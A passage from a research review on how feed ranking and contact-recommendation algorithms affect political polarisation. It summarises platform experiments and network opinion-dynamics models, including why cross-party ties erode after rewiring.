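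However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and a ranking that showed posts contradicting party stereotypes. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues detected no effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

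| | What changed | Platform and length | Attitudes and feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | Facebook, 2020 election | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed replaced by X's algorithm | X, seven weeks | Views moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, no change in affective polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | X, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
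| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings, mostly by content | Facebook, Reddit and X, six months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The experiments took place on different platforms and in different years, so they don't establish that ranking by content reduces hostility while ranking by source does not. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people who saw little politics, and about a third of the posts their participants viewed were political. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of ranking to the same users. The added-news ranking comes closest to this, and its effect of 0.044 standard deviations was about the same as the 0.042 for promoting constructive posts and demoting hostile ones.

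### Whether X's algorithm favours hostile contact

Chitra and Musco assume that a platform gains engagement by showing people what they agree with. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) found something closer to the opposite on X. The study compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values in their feeds, using a standard list of 19 values that includes tradition, security and caring for others. A language model identified which of these each post expressed.

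People tended to follow accounts that reflected their values, but X's algorithm tended to favour posts that conflicted with those values, more so for Democrats (Petrova, 2026, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*). Epstein and colleagues think replies are responsible. People usually liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats replied to posts that on average conflicted slightly with their values. If X treats a reply as a sign of interest, arguing with a post will bring more posts like it. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*), so they would need a large weight in the ranking to have this effect.

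The study was observational, so it can't confirm that replies are the cause. Petrova also reports that posts popular across the platform tended to fit Republican values better. An algorithm that favoured popular posts would therefore show Democrats more posts that conflicted with their values, even if it didn't use their replies. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes, which is consistent with this.

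Some accounts of the study claim more than its results support. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. That is hard to reconcile with the study's findings that people's likes and reposts match their values and that replies are rare.

The study measured neither hostility nor the party of the people posting, so it doesn't show that X increased hostile contact between the parties. A friendly post about religious tradition from a fellow Democrat could conflict with a Democrat's values, and a furious attack on Republicans might match them.

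*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed more posts hostile to a political out-group than a chronological feed did. But a Democrat's attack on Republicans counts as hostile to an out-group even when only Democrats see it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, but did not establish whether those posts were hostile. Together, these results plausibly mean that the algorithm gives Democrats on X more hostile contact with the other party. This reading is less plausible for Republicans.

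If X does give more weight to opponents, the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts less polarisation. In the ten-person network, doubling the weight of each cross tie and reducing the weight of ties to allies by the same total amount would lower P from 1.11 to 0.40. None of the experiments on X found that its algorithm brings the two sides together, which again suggests that what opponents post matters as well as how much of it people see.

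Epstein and colleagues have built a browser extension that ranks posts by the values users say they hold. Epstein concedes that this could produce feeds that only echo people's tastes. It would probably reduce both hostility and contact with the other side. Classifying the posts the researchers collected from both feeds by tone and by the author's party could answer the open question directly.

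## Why clusters re-form after a network is rewired

The methods for choosing ties assume that the network stays as the planner leaves it. On a real platform, people keep dropping contacts and the platform keeps suggesting new ones, so groups the planner joined may separate again. Researchers study this with co-evolution models, in which opinions and ties affect each other.

### A race between persuasion and rewiring

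Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, describe perhaps the simplest such model. Each person holds one of many possible opinions, such as a religion. At every step, the model picks a person at random. With probability φ, that person moves one of their ties to someone who shares their opinion. Otherwise, they copy the opinion of a random contact. So φ sets how fast people rewire relative to how fast they change opinions. If φ is 0.2, people move, on average, one tie for every four opinions they copy.

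In Holme and Newman's model, the network always ends up as separate groups whose members all agree. The size of the groups depends on φ, the share of updates that move a tie rather than copy an opinion. They simulated 3,200 people with an average of four contacts each and ten people per opinion at the start. When φ was above about 0.46, or roughly 85 moved ties for every 100 copied opinions, only small groups formed. Below that, one giant group emerged, and when rewiring was slow enough, most people came to share an opinion.

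The ten-person network with five cross ties, from earlier sections, shows why the relative speed of rewiring and persuasion matters. If a person with one cross tie moves it to an ally, the number of cross ties falls from five to four. If they instead adopt their opponent's opinion, they change camps. Their original cross tie no longer crosses the divide, but their ties to four former allies now do, so the number rises to eight.

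If nobody changed their mind, the number of cross ties could only fall. By Holme and Newman's formula, 37% of them would remain once people had made as many moves as there are ties, and 5% after three times as many moves. A platform that adds cross ties once therefore gives people more time to persuade each other but does not change φ. Permanently slowing the rewiring could change the outcome.

### Two camps or many fragments

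Political disputes often have two sides. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) simulated 100 people split evenly between two opinions and compared two rules for moving a tie. One let people connect to anyone who agreed with them. The other limited them to friends of friends who agreed, as a platform's suggestions might.

When people could connect to anyone, frequent rewiring usually produced two camps of nearly equal size. When they could connect only to friends of friends, the network broke into many small groups and isolated individuals. In networks where a person's contacts tend to know each other, the most common group size was about eight. Fragments also began to split off at low rewiring rates, whereas networks where people could connect to anyone split at a fairly sharp threshold.

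Under the friend-of-friend rule, a group that has split off can never rejoin the rest, because its members have no friends of friends outside it. If people can instead connect to anyone who agrees with them, like-minded fragments can still merge. Letting a tenth of the moves go to someone with the opposite opinion didn't prevent this. The friend-of-friend simulations took longer to settle and left mostly isolated people, who can't reconnect in this model.

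On a real platform, someone without contacts can search for people or import an address book, so the model probably exaggerates isolation. But it suggests that the timing of a one-off intervention matters. While the camps are still connected, new ties between them can lead to more suggested contacts across the divide, but a group that has already split off needs a direct tie from outside.

### Unfollowing and suggestions together

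People in Veider and colleagues' main simulations accept only like-minded contacts, so the results can't show whether friend-of-friend suggestions would divide a network without that preference. Bhalla and colleagues separated the preference from the suggestions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In each round, their simulation removes about 10% of the ties and adds the same number. The more two people's expressed opinions differ, the more likely the simulation is to remove their tie, which represents confirmation bias. It then connects people to random friends of friends, which represents a platform's suggestions. In comparison runs, it removes or adds ties at random.

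On most of the networks Bhalla and colleagues tried, including ones from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, polarisation rose substantially only when biased removal of ties was combined with friend-of-friend suggestions. It rose very slowly with biased removal and random suggestions, and hardly changed with random removal and friend-of-friend suggestions. The researchers had expected confirmation bias by itself to be enough to increase polarisation.

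A simple calculation helps explain the result. Suppose there are two large, equal camps whose members never change sides, and a share c of all ties crosses the divide. People are b times as likely to drop a given opponent as a given ally. A dropped tie then crosses the divide with probability bc/(1 − c + bc). A random new contact is an opponent half of the time, and a random friend of a friend is an opponent with probability 2c(1 − c). The share c settles where people gain ties across the divide as fast as they lose them.

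| How often people drop opponents | Cross share with random suggestions | Cross share with friends of friends |
|---|---|---|
| As often as allies | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as often | 40% | 37% |
| 3 times as often | 25% | 0% |

Random suggestions keep including opponents however few cross ties are left, but friend-of-friend suggestions include fewer as cross ties disappear. Let c be the share of ties that cross the divide, and b be how many times as likely a cross tie is to be dropped as a tie within a camp. When c is small, opponents make up about 2c of friend-of-friend suggestions and cross ties make up about bc of dropped ties, so cross ties vanish if b is 2 or more. In Bhalla and colleagues' model, b also grows as the camps' opinions move apart, which speeds up the separation.

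Ties between opponents also disappear if people drop ties at random but accept allies more than twice as often as opponents. In the earlier follow-back experiments, people followed back allies three to four times as often as opponents, although the accounts they followed back belonged to strangers rather than friends of friends.

In this calculation, the starting share of cross ties doesn't affect the share at which the network settles. Mixing the network once would therefore only delay the outcome, unless there were no cross ties before the mixing. A lasting change to the platform's suggestions does affect the outcome. If people drop opponents three times as often as allies, and the platform makes one suggestion in five at random, the share of cross ties settles at about 9% instead of 0%.

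Bhalla and colleagues found that polarisation stayed low in dense networks, even with both mechanisms. This happens once people have about as many contacts as the square root of the network's size, or 32 in a network of 1,000 people. Nearly everyone is then a friend of a friend, so the suggestions are close to random. A platform with 100 million users would need about 10,000 contacts per person, so density is unlikely to keep polarisation low there.

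Bhalla and colleagues usually protected 5% of ties from removal, to represent relatives and co-workers whom people keep regardless of politics. Without protected ties, the network splintered and polarisation came close to its maximum. In a network with 25 ties per person, protecting 5% gives each person an average of 1.25 permanent ties, about half of which cross the divide by chance. The formula given earlier for two equal camps implies that those ties would hold polarisation to about 20% of its maximum even if every other cross tie disappeared. A one-off intervention could therefore achieve more by creating a few ties that people have a reason to keep than by creating many that they soon drop.

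### Whether opinions revert

When the camps separate again, losing the new ties reverses the whole effect of the intervention if people have an innate opinion to return to, as they do in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the DeGroot model, people have no innate opinions, so if the intervention lasts long enough for everyone to agree, they still agree after the network splits because each group is averaging identical opinions.

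*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) proves that DeGroot-style averaging can never polarise people, however strongly they prefer similar contacts. Its own model adds biased assimilation, the tendency to give undue weight to evidence that supports one's existing view. With two groups, a strong enough bias (1 or more on the model's scale) can polarise them. With a weaker bias, they either continue to disagree or reach consensus, and the more homophilous the network is, the weaker the bias must be for them to reach consensus. So a temporary increase in contact could have a permanent effect in one model but not in another, even if the same ties appear and disappear.

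### Clusters that nobody wants

*Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) presents a model in which polarisation arises even though people have no preference for those who agree with them. The platform tends to suggest people who share many contacts with the user. This produces tight-knit groups, which develop their own opinions because their members hear little from outside.

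That seems to contradict Bhalla and colleagues, whose simulations also needed biased unfollowing. The results probably differ because the models choose among friends of friends in different ways. In Bhalla and colleagues' simulations, every friend of a friend has the same chance of being suggested, including someone from another group who shares only one contact with the user. If the chance instead grows with the square of the number of shared contacts, a candidate with eight is 64 times as likely to be suggested as a candidate with one. If the user accepts, each of the two people gains a shared contact with the other's contacts, and the group becomes tighter still.

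Santos and colleagues also considered a case in which some people move towards outsiders' opinions and others move away from them. Connecting people who share few contacts moderated opinions in that case. This is consistent with the earlier finding that joining the two most opposed people can backfire in models with repulsion, because people who share few contacts may well hold similar or middling opinions.

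In a summary for the Institute for Advanced Study in Amsterdam, the researchers write that platforms probably do favour people with many shared contacts in their suggestions, and that small changes to those suggestions could have significant effects. If platforms do favour shared contacts, adding distant ties once would leave in place the rule that builds the clusters, and the platform would have to change that rule.

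### Mixing opinion and shared contacts

Real recommenders use both shared contacts and shared interests. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, model the combination. In each round, every user i receives one suggestion, which is person j with probability

ρHᵢⱼ + (1 − ρ)Sᵢⱼ.

Hᵢⱼ measures how close the two people's opinions are, Sᵢⱼ measures how many contacts they share, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on opinion. Apart from a little noise, H is proportional to the distance between their opinions raised to the power −β, and S to the number of shared contacts raised to the power η. H and S are each scaled so that their values for all of i's candidates add up to 1. If β is 4 and only opinion counted, someone whose opinion is 1 point away would be 16 times as likely to be picked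 as someone 2 points away.

The user always accepts, then drops one existing contact at random. This keeps the number of ties constant and represents a limited budget of attention. It also means that nobody unfollows opponents on purpose, so any clusters come from the suggestions. After everyone has had a turn, all opinions change at once:

xᵢ ← 0.99xᵢ + 0.1 × (average of tanh(0.3xⱼ) over i's contacts).

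The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so a contact with an opinion of 10 has hardly more influence than one at 7. Without influence from others, an opinion moves 1% closer to 0 each round. Even with that influence, opinions stay between −10 and 10. In this model, everyone in a connected network whose ties are fixed or change at random ends up with the same extreme opinion, about 9.9 or −9.9.

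Dantas Franco and colleagues mostly simulated 100 people. When suggestions depended strongly on similarity (β and η both well above 1), the population polarised whether opinion or shared contacts had more weight. More weight on opinion split the population into two groups of about the same size, while more weight on shared contacts produced one large group and many small ones with the opposite opinion. Matching by opinion also caused a split at a weaker dependence on similarity than matching by shared contacts did.

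When matching by opinion stayed strong but the dependence on shared contacts was weak (η below 1), the network stayed in one piece for ρ between about 0.5 and 0.75, with two camps whose opinions were less extreme. At lower values of ρ everyone agreed, and at higher values the camps drew apart and their opinions became more extreme again.

Moderation appears between agreement and separation because of the opinion rule. The table shows the opinions two equal camps would end up with if everyone had the same share of ties to the other camp and all ties stayed fixed.

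| Share of ties that cross | Final opinions |
|---|---|
| 0% | −9.9 and 9.9 |
| 10% | −7.9 and 7.9 |
| 20% | −5.6 and 5.6 |
| 25% | −4.3 and 4.3 |
| 30% | Everyone at 9.9, or everyone at −9.9 |

Contact with the other camp cancels some of the reinforcement people get from their own. When this contact exceeds about 27%, the balance between the camps is unstable, and a slight advantage for one grows until everybody joins it. A planner who kept adding cross ties would therefore reach the most moderate outcome first, but end with everybody at the same extreme. Models in which agreement lies in the middle can't produce this result.

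The finding that a slight reliance on shared contacts prevents fragmentation is consistent with the results of Santos and colleagues, whose model corresponds to ρ = 0. In their model, clusters form because suggestions depend strongly on shared contacts. With η at 3 and the noise at 0.01, one of the values that Dantas Franco and colleagues tried, someone with four shared contacts is about 60 million times as likely to be picked as someone with none. With η at 0.2, the ratio falls to about three, so suggestions are fairly close to random and reach outside the user's group.

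The benefit may therefore come mostly from ignoring opinion, with shared contacts adding little. The supplementary material by Dantas Franco and colleagues supports this. When ρ was above 0.65, opinions were least extreme if η was negative, meaning the platform was more likely to suggest people with few shared contacts. A simplified version of the model for large groups also lost all its cross ties once the equivalent of η rose above 1. But suggestions based on shared contacts are more useful to people than random ones, and a platform is more likely to adopt them.

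One-off changes to the network disappear quickly in this model. If people have 20 contacts each, a tie lasts about ten rounds on average, because either person may drop it. Opinions fade by only 1% a round and take far longer to settle. Any lasting effect on opinions would have to come from the suggestions that continue after the intervention.

### Guiding the rewiring over time

In *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action*, Everall, Frei and Ringsmuth (2023) studied a planner who influences new ties throughout the process. The original version, by Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth (2023), simulates 1,089 people with opinions between −1 and 1 on whether to cooperate in protecting a shared resource, such as the climate. Most are slightly opposed at first. They gain new contacts according to one of several rules and drop existing ones at random.

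Connecting people with opposite opinions made the population reach cooperation sooner than in a fixed network, while connecting people with similar opinions delayed it. Whether the new contact was a friend of a friend or came from another cluster made little difference.

Everall and colleagues revised the study in 2025, adding Facebook and Twitter networks and two recommenders: Twitter's Who to Follow and node2vec, which compares people's positions in the network. Connecting opposites did far better than either recommender and could speed up cooperation by about 20%, including in some cases where up to a third of the population had interactions that backfired. Connecting similar people led to cooperation only when people changed their opinions easily. Random rewiring ended with more cooperation than seven of the eight more complex algorithms, so a platform might get much of the benefit without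 knowing anyone's politics.

Two assumptions make these results hard to apply to political parties. In the original model, an outside influence such as policy or media coverage pushes everyone slightly towards cooperation. More contact between the camps spreads the opinion that already has this advantage, but a dispute between left and right may have no favoured side. People in the model are also as likely to keep a contact who disagrees with them as one who agrees, which Frei and colleagues call a strong assumption. The results may depend heavily on it, since in the calculation above cross ties can vanish if people are twice as likely to drop opponents.

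Cinus, Minici and colleagues simulated recommenders that suggest new contacts in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021). For the first half of each run, people received suggestions and dropped a random contact for each one they accepted. The recommender then stopped, and only opinions changed in the second half. The recommenders strengthened echo chambers significantly only if the network was considerably homophilous at the start. If the network already contained echo chambers, the recommenders made almost no difference. Both findings held in a bounded-confidence model and in one where people share evidence about a factual question.

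A recommender that does little harm in a mixed network could do much more harm in a moderately homophilous one, so a one-off intervention that mixes the network first might have lasting benefits. It also means that switching off a recommender may achieve little once echo chambers exist. But the simulated users drop contacts at random, and deliberate unfollowing could undo the mixing.

### Preferences for similar or different contacts

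Whether people should seek out similar or different contacts may depend on how opinions spread. In simple spread, a person's chance of adopting a new opinion rises in proportion to the number of their contacts who hold it. In complex spread, people need to hear the opinion from several contacts before they adopt it. *How social rewiring preferences bridge polarized communities* (Borges, Vasconcelos and Pinheiro, 2024) covers the range between the two by setting the probability of adoption to the share of a person's contacts who hold the opinion, raised to a power.

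If one contact in four disagrees with someone, that person switches opinion with a probability of 25% when the power is 1. With a power of 1.35, the probability is 15%, so a lone dissenter has little influence and each community tends to settle on its own opinion. With a power of 0.65, it is 41%, so minority opinions keep coming back and the population may never agree, even if it is well mixed.

Borges and colleagues simulated two weakly connected communities of 500 people each. With complex spread, the communities could stay divided for the whole simulation if rewiring was rare. At one rewiring attempt per 1,000 steps, each person had only about 2.5 attempts before the simulation ended. Above a critical rate of rewiring, the communities merged. They reached agreement faster when people were more likely to change a tie if their contacts were too similar to them. With simple spread, the opposite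 preference produced agreement better. The researchers conclude that only a mixture of the two preferences avoids polarisation across the whole range.

The preference for similarity in this model is weaker than its name suggests. Someone with many opposing contacts is more likely to change a tie, but they drop a contact at random and gain a random friend of one of their contacts, whatever that person's views. This helps to explain why the communities mix even when people want similar contacts. If people dropped opponents specifically, as in Bhalla and colleagues' model, the ties between communities would probably not last. The result still favours continuing interventions, because the communities merge through constant turnover rather than through the few ties that connect them at the start.

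### Simulating users with language models

All of these models reduce a person to a few rules. Researchers can instead have language models simulate users who read posts and decide what to share and whom to follow. They can then test reforms that depend on the content of posts, which a model with one number per person can't represent.

Veider and colleagues argue that simulations using language models are poorly suited to finding out what causes opinions to change, because the models have opaque biases from their training and don't reliably reproduce human decisions. If simulated partisans form clusters again after a reform, the cause might be the platform's design, or it might be the language model's bias towards portraying partisans as people who avoid each other. Repeating the simulation with a different model would be a partial check, but models trained on similar text could share that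 bias. Such simulations are more useful for finding reforms worth testing than for predicting how long a reform's effects would last.

Evidence from real platforms doesn't yet show which of the rule-based models is closest to reality either. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, found no uniform relationship between recommendation and polarisation, and more evidence about what people see than about changes in their attitudes. In the experiment on X, users kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced, which suggests that new ties can outlast the feed that created them, but the experiment lasted only seven weeks. To measure how quickly clusters re-form, researchers would need to add cross-party ties in some communities and not in others, then record for a year or more which ties people keep or drop and whom the platform suggests next.
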